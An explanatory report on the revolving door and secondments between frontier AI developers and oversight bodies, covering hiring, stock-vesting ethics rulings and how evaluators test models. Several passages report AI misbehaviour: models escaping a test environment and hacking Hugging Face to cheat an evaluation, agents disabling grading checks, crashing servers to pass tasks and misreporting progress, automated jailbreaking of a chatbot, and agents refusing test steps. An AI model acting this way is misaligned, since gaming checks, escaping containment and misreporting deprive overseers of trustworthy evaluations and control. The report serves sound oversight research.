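# Staff secondments and the revolving door between AI developers and oversight bodies

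## The public bodies that oversee frontier AI and why they hire from industry

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since 2023 several governments have set up oversight bodies, meaning public bodies that test, investigate or regulate frontier developers, with or without the power to compel them. These bodies need people who know how to build such models and how to break them, and most people with that experience got it at a frontier developer. Some staff therefore leave a developer for a government job, some work in government for a while with a job to return to, and some leave government for a developer. These moves bring knowledge into government, but they also put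 people with ties to a company in the position of judging it.

### AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced it that November as the AI Safety Institute. It took its current name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected the focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

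AISI's staff test models by trying to make them misbehave. In spring 2026, four staff members asked a chatbot how to make an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. AISI's red team, the people who attack systems to find their weak points, also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. AISI passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. DSIT (2026) wrote in its annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

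AISI's work does not rest on legal power. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and its tests do not certify any model as safe. Ministers hoped for an early warning system in which companies shared information voluntarily, but the companies do not tell AISI how they train their top models. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system the following month but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment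 Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Like AISI, it relies on voluntary agreements under which companies share details of their models. It had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the center into law and authorise $20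 million a year from 2027 to 2032. A House committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew that proposal and an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, is the only one of these bodies that can compel a frontier developer to act. It enforces the parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, that apply to providers of general-purpose models. The providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, in increasing order of force. The Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself with access that may extend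 to the source code, and require measures ranging from extra safeguards to taking the model off the market. Under the Act's *Article 101* (European Commission), it can fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to hand over information or give access. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

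The Office has started to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October the Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had hacked other firms, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. However, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

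All three bodies are small next to the companies they examine, and the published figures for them count different things. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the Office's staff total, which Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, gave in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a separate count for the two enforcement units, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a budget figure.

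| Body | Figure | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £360 million in government backing | May 2026 | The New York Times |
| AISI | About 250 staff, some 90 of them technical | August 2025 | Transformer |
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | March 2026 | DSIT |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | November 2026 | ABC News |
| AI Office | €46.5 million budget | Autumn 2025 | Transformer |
| AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit | Before August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
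| AI Office | 71 staff in the two enforcement units | August 2026 | Politis |

CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News. That would put AISI at roughly $80 million a year, so the £360 million presumably covers several years. ABC News calls CAISI "tiny" but gives no headcount. The AI Office's total headcount overstates its strength against frontier developers, because it includes units for robotics, health and innovation. The 71 people in the enforcement units are a better guide. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at only 36, somewhat below Virkkunen's number. The European Commission expects about 40 more contract posts in 2027 (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). These start as one-year contracts and can run for at most six years, so experienced staff will keep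 returning to the job market.

### Why the expertise sits in a few companies

Training a frontier model takes computing power that very few organisations can pay for. Obernolte told his committee he was concerned that advanced AI research might happen only behind closed doors, at large companies with the resources. Testing was also concentrated when the UK founded its institute. DSIT found that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of these evaluations took place inside the top companies, and that governments could not verify the results.

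This limits what an oversight body can teach its own recruits. A graduate who joins AISI can learn how to break a chatbot from outside, which takes access and practice, but not how a company trains its models, because companies keep that secret. That knowledge matters for some tasks. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that writing good rules, such as how much computing power should bring a model under regulation, takes people who understand "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment". The AI Act also lets the Office appoint independent experts to evaluate models, but Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

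The AI Office is at a further disadvantage because it can hire only EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface calls the pool of AI talent with a European nationality "very small". AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Developers offer higher pay than any of these bodies.

Publicly named recruits have come from both AI developers and other oversight bodies. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. The AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, and at least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025.

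The oversight bodies also hire from outside industry. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jan Brauner, the AI Office's first safety hire, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. The staff counts above don't separate people by former employer, so the share from frontier developers is unknown. Oversight bodies probably depend on industry most for people who have worked on training a frontier model, and less for people who test one from outside.

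### Secondment, revolving door, capture and recusal

A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while keeping a job, or a right to return to it, at another. For example, an Anthropic engineer might spend a year on a government test team and then return to Anthropic. The revolving door is a broader term for the movement of people between a regulated industry and the bodies that oversee it, in either direction, with or without a job to return to. Irving's move from DeepMind to AISI is one example, and an AISI tester taking a job at OpenAI would be another.

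Regulatory capture happens when an oversight body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. For example, after years of friendly dealings with the big meat processors, a food inspectorate might start visiting only on days when the processors are ready.

Recusal means withdrawing from decisions in which one has a conflict of interest, as when an official who owns shares in Anthropic leaves the room whenever colleagues discuss its models. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early backer of Anthropic, instead removed the conflict by selling his stake after joining. He told The New York Times that this was an "expensive" choice. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion when he said it.

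### Competence, judgment and perceived independence

Arguments about hiring from industry tend to conflate competence, judgment about incidents and perceived independence, though each can change without the others. Competence is the ability to find out what a model can do and what went wrong with it. Judgment about incidents is how officials interpret those facts, such as deciding how serious an event is and who should hear about it that day. Perceived independence is the confidence of outsiders, including legislators, other governments and the public, that no company shaped the officials' conclusions.

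An event from July 2026 shows how hiring from industry can affect an official's competence, judgment and credibility in different ways. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reported that the aim was to cheat on an evaluation. An official who used to run such tests at a developer could probably reconstruct the escape much faster than a career civil servant. She may also have seen so many leaky test environments that she treats this escape as an engineering mistake, where a newcomer would have raised the alarm. Or she may recognize from experience that it is unusual, when a newcomer would not. And if she left OpenAI only last year, a legislator may distrust her report even if it is accurate.

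A body that refused to hire anyone from industry would look independent, but it might need weeks for a test that takes AISI's red team an afternoon. Sunak argued for the institute by saying that "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework". Former company staff can test models well and still leave the public unsure whose side they are on.

Most research on the revolving door concerns regulators that can punish companies, such as financial supervisors who fine banks. Researchers can test, for example, whether officials who later joined the industry had imposed smaller penalties than their colleagues. AISI and CAISI impose no penalties, so they can't be studied this way. The harm to look for at these bodies is a softened finding, such as a report that calls a weakness moderate when the tester thought it severe, or a warning delayed until the model is already in wide use. AISI released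 its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after Anthropic announced it. If AISI had released them six weeks later, it would have broken no rule, and few outsiders would have known they were late.

Much of the work never becomes public. AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on models in 2026, and in August Congress began asking why. The reason could as easily be political direction as sympathy with the companies, and outsiders cannot tell which. Both bodies also need the companies' consent to get access to models, which gives them a reason to be tactful regardless of who works there. Anyone who blames a mild report on a former OpenAI employee has to rule out that explanation first.

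The AI Office is more like the regulators in the existing studies, and a fine from the Commission would leave a record, because the provider has a right to a hearing and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the amount. But officials exercise much of their discretion before a fine is considered. The Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider, the provider can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that no further action is needed. A lenient official could accept too little at each of these steps.

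## How staff enter: recruitment, secondment, leave and part-time advice

An official's incentive to go easy on a company depends partly on how they came to the job. A researcher who resigns from OpenAI to join AISI has no OpenAI job to return to, while one on secondment might still be receiving OpenAI shares and would expect to work for the same managers again within a year or two.

### Recruitment of former company staff

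Most known moves from frontier developers into oversight bodies are ordinary changes of employer, in which the government pays the whole salary and the former company cannot recall the recruit. Recruits can reach senior posts. Jade Leung, who came to AISI from OpenAI, became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

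Pay makes recruitment difficult. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) job notice, *Expression of Interest*, lists five technical grades with salaries from £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The civil service base salary for the top two grades is £74,605, and AISI adds a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to reach £145,000. It also makes a pension contribution of 28.97%, but on the base salary alone, which comes to about £21,600 at the top. According to The New York Times, only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, or about $195,000, and many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to take what some called a "tour of duty". AISI's ceiling is about a tenth of an offer of $2 million a year.

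Employees at technology companies receive much of their pay as restricted stock units. Each unit is a promise of one share, which the employee receives on a set date if still employed. Units are unvested until then. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, people who resign typically forfeit their unvested units. They keep the shares they already own unless conflict rules make them sell. Forfeiture makes it harder to hire from a frontier developer, but it also removes much of the recruit's financial interest in the company.

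AISI also had to hire faster than the civil service normally does. In the AI industry a candidate can go from application to first day in a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which enforces fair and open competition for government jobs, can exempt appointments from that competition. From 2024 it let AISI fill a small number of specialist posts under "class approvals", which cover a whole type of role, if AISI gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews. It later raised the number of posts. The Commission describes such exemptions as a way to get rare skills for a fixed period, so people who enter this way may soon be looking for their next job. It publishes only the exemptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above, so the list is little help in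 finding out which companies AISI's researchers came from.

Recruits have no guaranteed job in industry afterwards and no obligation to return there. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists Geoffrey Irving, who joined from DeepMind, as a former chief scientist.

### Secondment

In a secondment, the organisation lending the employee remains their employer. It usually keeps paying the salary, though the host may reimburse some or all of it. The lending organisation can end the secondment on terms agreed in advance. Secondees keep any shares and pension rights their employer gives them and expect to return. Secondments into the UK government typically last between three months and two years, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Terms vary considerably between schemes.

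| Scheme | Who can lend staff | Who pays | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (US) | Universities, state and local governments, some nonprofits | Lender and agency, by negotiation | Up to two years, extendable to four |
| Seconded national experts (European Commission) | Mainly national administrations | Lender, with a daily allowance from the Commission | Six months to two years, normally extendable to four |
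| Open-Source AI Fellowship (UK) | UK organisations | A Meta grant, up to £85,000 a year | 12 months |
| Industry 100 (UK) | Mainly companies | Lender | Part-time |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US agencies borrow people from outside the federal government. The National Science Foundation has long used it to bring in professors to run grant programmes. Companies cannot lend staff under the Act, so CAISI could use it to borrow a machine-learning professor from Stanford but not an engineer from OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) recommends short "tours of service" more generally to fill technical gaps.

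Under the European Commission's rules, seconded national experts come mainly from ministries, regulators and other public administrations in the member states. The Commission can make exceptions, for instance for universities and non-profit research bodies, but a frontier developer would not qualify. The expert's employer can ask for them back, normally with three months' notice.

Both sets of rules exclude company employees, so the AI Office can get people who have recently trained a frontier model only by recruiting them.

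The UK is more permissive. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that several organisations had placed staff in the now-abolished DSIT. One was the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy. It hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then immediately seconded them back to the same job. The official's work may not have changed, but their employer was now a body that lobbies on AI policy. Rules that stop former civil servants from lobbying their old colleagues may not cover someone who stays in the same government job.

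openDemocracy (2026) also reported that the Blair Institute paid for one of its policy advisers, Tom Westgarth, to work in DSIT from November 2024. A month earlier Faculty, a British AI company, had sent the department a mid-level employee for four months. The government declined to describe the work. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, but from other departments, and there's no evidence that the secondment helped. None of these lenders trains frontier models, and none of the placements was in AISI.

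Meta, which does train large models, came closer. It funded a fellowship through a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, according to the UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*. The Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) requires fellows to have a UK employer and a contract that outlasts the fellowship, so Meta pays but does not have to supply the staff. One fellow, Shan Luo, is a robotics academic, according to King's College London's *King's robotics and AI specialist helps government upgrade public services*. The fellows were to join DSIT's Incubator for AI, which builds software for civil servants, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). They do not test models for AISI, but Meta could still benefit, since the government suggested that they build their tools on open models such as Meta's Llama.

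### Industry 100

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helps organisations respond to serious cyber-attacks and already takes secondees from industry. Its Industry 100 scheme, which began in 2017, brings in company specialists after security vetting, typically for between a day a month and a day a week. Their employers go on paying them. The centre gets people who know how a bank's or a telecoms company's systems work, at almost no cost in salary, and the companies get staff who understand the threats better.

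Secondees under this scheme spend most of the week working at their own company. That would be a problem at AISI, where a secondee's colleagues may know of a weakness in a rival company's unreleased model. The scheme also has many companies to draw on, so the centre can usually keep secondees away from cases involving their own employer. AISI would have perhaps half a dozen companies that could usefully lend it staff, and those are the companies it tests.

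In a typical cyber-attack, the company is the victim and wants the government to find out what happened. But when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was the source of the harm, and an OpenAI secondee working on that incident would have been investigating their own employer. Industry 100 is therefore a good model for pooling knowledge about attackers, or for getting help from developers that have no part in the incident, but a poor one for investigating a developer.

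### No documented loans from frontier developers

There is no documented case of a frontier developer seconding staff directly into AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. Most people who move from a developer to one of these bodies leave the company first and are then recruited.

That does not prove that loans never happen. AISI's careers page mentions secondments and consulting contracts as alternatives to ordinary employment, but it does not list the lenders. Ramsay (2026), in *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it*, reported that the UK Treasury counted 41 secondments into the department in the year to September 2026 but withheld the companies' names as personal data, although it had released the same information a year earlier. An engineer from an AI developer could spend six months at AISI without any public record.

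A loan of company staff to an oversight body is most likely in the UK, because the EU scheme and the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act both exclude companies. In the United States, company employees now have another way to enter government.

### Leave of absence and the US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies for two years. Most are early-career engineers with no employer to return to. The programme also takes experienced engineering managers on leave from partner companies, and these managers could have divided loyalties. An OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency was recruiting more than 100 of them.

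OPM named the first 29 partners, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google Public Sector, which sells Google's services to government. Anthropic was not among them. Partners can nominate their own staff, and they have agreed to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards, according to Fortune (2025).

The hiring agency pays the salary, which Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) put at $150,000 to $200,000 and Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* put at $135,000 to $195,000. Managers become full-time federal employees during the posting, so their companies have no direct way to recall them. They do not have to sell their stock. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, expected the companies to take them back but left that decision to each company, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*.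 The company therefore controls the job the manager hopes to return to, and often the stock as well, which may keep vesting only while the manager formally remains its employee.

Tech Force hiring has been slow. By May 2026 agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 500 had started by November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Dawn Zimmer, a Department of Energy official, blamed lengthy onboarding.

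The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, takes part in the U.S. Tech Force. Its *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) describes an "industry track", in which company nominees apply through job announcements that do not appear in public searches. Appointments last up to two years and can be extended to four. OPM can exempt them from the department's headcount limits, which would help a body as small as CAISI.

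Even so, the programme was not built for testing frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* concluded from the published material that it leans towards modernising old government systems, and suggested adding AI evaluation to its projects. Conflict rules also make such testing harder, because Commerce bars fellows from any matter that directly and predictably affects their outside employer. A manager on leave from OpenAI could rebuild a grants database without much trouble, but could not work on an OpenAI model at CAISI. The bar might also cover tests of Anthropic's models, if a bad result for Anthropic would clearly help OpenAI.

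### The Justice Department's opinion on unvested stock

Before companies sent managers into government, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had to know whether the managers' company stock could keep vesting while they served. Section 209 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take outside pay for their government work, and both the payer and the employee can go to prison. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that stock awarded before government service can generally keep vesting during it.

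The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) uses a hypothetical case. In December 2024, a large, publicly traded technology company with a diversified business awards an employee restricted stock units that vest every quarter for three years, on the sole condition that the employee stays with the company. In January 2026, the employee takes unpaid leave for a 12-month federal job, and the stock continues to vest.

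OPM accepted that the stock was a contribution to a federal employee's salary from an outside source. The dispute was whether it was compensation *for* the government work. The Office's earlier opinions require an "intentional, direct link" between the two, and it looks for one by weighing six factors:

1. whether the agency and the company have substantial dealings with each other;
2. whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf;
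3. whether the company has said that it means to pay for government service;
4. whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
5. whether people outside government get the same payments;
6. whether the company distributes the payments on a basis unrelated to government service.

Much of the Office's argument depends on the sixth factor. Company A fixed the amount and the dates before anyone discussed a government job, and the stock would vest the same way if the employee were on parental leave. The Office reasoned that the company was paying for past work and giving the employee a reason to stay. The third factor requires only that a company confirm it does not intend to pay for government service, which the Office calls a low bar. On the second factor, the Office relied on recusal, because OPM had asked it to assume that Tech Force members would stay out of any matter affecting their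 company. An employee who does so has little influence that the company could pay for.

Under the Office's conditions, companies should make any discretionary stock awards before they start choosing nominees, because an award just before or after a nomination could look like payment for taking the government post. They should not give better benefits for government leave than for comparable leave, for example by providing health insurance only during government leave. The Office said that granting new stock during the posting could break the law in some circumstances. It did not consider executives' pay packages or stock in start-ups.

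Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, welcomed the result. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026), he argued that nearly everyone the government wanted from the private sector would have deferred pay of this kind, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable". He stressed that the opinion binds the whole executive branch and promised more exchange programmes.

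The opinion's reasoning would fit CAISI much less well than the agency in its hypothetical case. The Office warned that a company's contract could be a problem if the agency is small and the contract large. CAISI is very small and needs the cooperation of the handful of developers it deals with. OPM had also described Tech Force members as people who work on discrete technology projects and do not make policy. A CAISI tester may not make policy either, but could write the finding that delays a release. And OpenAI, unlike Company A, was not publicly traded when the Office wrote its opinion and does little besides AI. The Office said its answer depends on the facts of each case, so a developer could not safely treat the opinion as permission to send staff to CAISI.

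Ethics lawyers told Nextgov/FCW they were sceptical of the arrangement. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, thought the main risk was of breaching a different statute, section 208, which bars officials from matters in which they have a financial interest. He doubted that recusal would be easy for people who advise the government on AI while holding AI stock, and said that in the Bush administration "this would have been a no-go". Michael Fallings, a lawyer at the firm Tully Rinckey, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company.

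Painter's objection concerns the recusal that the Office assumed, and does not show that the Office misread section 209. If recusal fails in practice, so does much of the reasoning on influence. Brown's objection would apply even if recusal worked, because she thinks the managers should leave their companies altogether.

Kupor told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that the experience these people bring was worth some risk, and that OPM would not put them in a position to make purchasing decisions. That safeguard suits an agency that buys software, but it would not stop them from softening a test report.

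### What $2 million of unvested stock does to an official's incentives

Suppose an engineer takes unpaid leave from a frontier developer for a federal job and keeps $2 million of unvested stock units, each worth one share. She has no other shares and does nothing to offset the risk. If the share price rises or falls by 2%, her holding gains or loses $40,000.

Ordinary federal salaries could not exceed $195,200 in 2025, according to the US General Services Administration's guide *Compensation and benefits*. Even if she earns the maximum, a 2% move is worth about a fifth of her annual salary, and a move of just under 10% is worth all of it. The proportions are almost the same at AISI, where the £145,000 salary ceiling is worth about $195,000.

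If the $2 million vests in equal quarterly parts over three years, as in the Justice Department's example, she receives about $667,000 a year in stock at a constant share price. That is more than three times her government salary, before tax.

A routine test report would rarely move a developer's value by 2%, but a finding that delayed its most important model might. The engineer could still be scrupulous, and the conflict rules should keep her away from that report. But the $40,000 at stake gives outsiders a reason to doubt her that they would not have if she had resigned and forfeited the stock.

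### Part-time advice

Part-time advisers usually keep another job, so the public body may pay them little while their other employer pays them a lot. Because they never leave that job, neither side has to recall them. They generally keep their shares, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

Laura Gilbert's arrangement shows that a single adviser can have several loyalties. She founded the Incubator for AI and left government in January 2025. She then joined the Ellison Institute of Technology, founded by Oracle's Larry Ellison. Her OpenUK profile, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, lists one day a week on secondment to DSIT as an AI adviser and another at the Tony Blair Institute.

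Ministers can also appoint advisers directly. A reply to a parliamentary question, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), supplied a list of the department's direct appointees with their pay, hours and expected end dates. The list included Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had advised the prime minister on AI.

Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he planned to take a role at Anthropic as well. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told the chair of the Commons science committee that officials had agreed in August that he could do both under certain conditions, such as recusing himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The Anthropic role became public on 2 September. Clifford resigned from ARIA four days later, saying he did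 not want the role to distract from the agency's work. He stayed on until 6 November under further conditions, which included a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic.

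## What industry experience adds to technical competence

Oversight bodies tolerate these conflicts of interest because they expect people from frontier developers to notice things that other testers miss. Whether this expectation is right depends on how much of the work an outsider can learn and how long a former insider's knowledge stays current.

### Getting a model to show its full ability

If a model fails to carry out a cyber-attack in a test, it may be unable to do it, or the tester may have prompted it badly, given it no tools or stopped it too soon. Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers might tell the model to break a problem into steps, give it a command line, or pick the best of many answers. They might also build a scaffold, a program that lets the model plan, act and correct itself over many turns. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation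 experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. A careless test can therefore make a model look like one trained with a fraction of the compute.

AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Developers' staff get plenty of practice at it, since their employers want each new model to score as high as possible. But AISI has written down much of the craft. Its checklist covers baselines, pilot studies, prompts and scaffolds, and researchers report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. A working group keeps revising the parts that rest on intuition. A good graduate with that checklist and a few months of practice can probably do most of this work.

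### Reading the logs

An AI agent leaves a log of its reasoning, commands and errors, but evaluators usually publish only the share of tasks it solved. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they misreport their progress or do something disruptive.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a test with a misleadingly low pass rate. They ran agents ten times on each of 40 hacking challenges. The scores were lower than expected, so they read some of the failed attempts and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only a few of these refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. The test had partly measured the agents' reluctance, which an attacker might find a way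 around.

Logs can also show that a score is too high. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old logs and found models looking up answers online and disabling the checks that graded their code. On one internal benchmark, models were supposed to exploit a specific software flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the logs they passed by crashing the server instead. The figure was 0.3% or less on the two public benchmarks. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

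Outsiders have become good at reading agent logs. Dubois and her co-authors worked at AISI, CAISI, universities and independent research groups, and none listed a frontier developer as an affiliation. AISI has since released *Transect* (2026), a tool that turns a long log into an account of what the agent did, with links back to the source. But developers keep the logs from training and everyday use to themselves, so someone who has never worked at a developer has had little chance to learn what a training run looks like when it starts to go wrong.

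### Weak safety claims, and what to ask a company for

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to avoid racist remarks, mostly while it answered factual questions. After they trained it to write poetry, it still answered the questions politely but was "very happy" to write racist poems. Someone who has seen this happen would know to ask a company whether its safety tests cover every kind of task its model now does.

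Irving also described an experiment that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which pairs of people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. A debater defending a wrong answer could win with a long, complicated argument. The honest opponent suspected a flaw but couldn't find it, and the liar could say that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Developers hope to have models help supervise stronger models, partly by explaining and criticising answers, and Irving said the problem the experiment exposed has no good solution yet. An official who knew about the experiment would press a company that relied on such a method. The result is public, so she could know about it without having worked at OpenAI.

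Inside experience probably helps more in deciding what to ask for. A former employee knows which records a company keeps, which team holds them and how long they take to produce. That matters at AISI because each request uses up some of a developer's goodwill. AISI can also lose developers' cooperation for reasons unrelated to its own work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Staff experience would not have helped during the 17 days before AISI regained access.

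### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) does not name the staff involved or their former employers, so readers can only infer from the steps of the evaluation where industry experience mattered.

CAISI first ran DeepSeek's model on rented chips, using the developer's recommended settings for options such as the maximum text length and how long the model may reason. A wrong setting can lower a model's scores without any visible error. To check for this, the staff ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and got the same result DeepSeek had reported. These steps take experience of running large models, which people gain at cloud companies and universities as well as at developers.

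CAISI's evaluators gave every model the same scaffold and the same budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. They committed to nine benchmarks without selecting them by their results, so they could not drop any with unwelcome scores. Two were not public, which made it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained on the answers. One of those two, PortBench, is CAISI's own test of rewriting a software tool in another programming language. People who have worked at a developer know how companies choose flattering benchmarks, although academic researchers have long complained about the practice too.

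| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science questions but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench. To combine the results, CAISI used a method from exam research. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 should have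 about a 75% chance.

DeepSeek's own figures showed its model performing on par with American models that were about two months old. CAISI judged it to be on par with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. An official who accepted the company's report would have underestimated the gap by about six months.

The eight-month estimate also depends on CAISI's testing choices. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move. Across seven benchmarks, success rates rose by as much as 25%, and newer models gained most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. CAISI capped its agents at one million tokens or less per task, while AISI allows up to 50 million on its harder hacking challenges. In a separate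 study of cyber skills alone, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model lagged by only four to seven months.

CAISI's steps required good engineers and some suspicion of company benchmarks, but no developer secrets. Testing a closed model would have been harder, because CAISI would have needed the developer to run it and hand over its reasoning.
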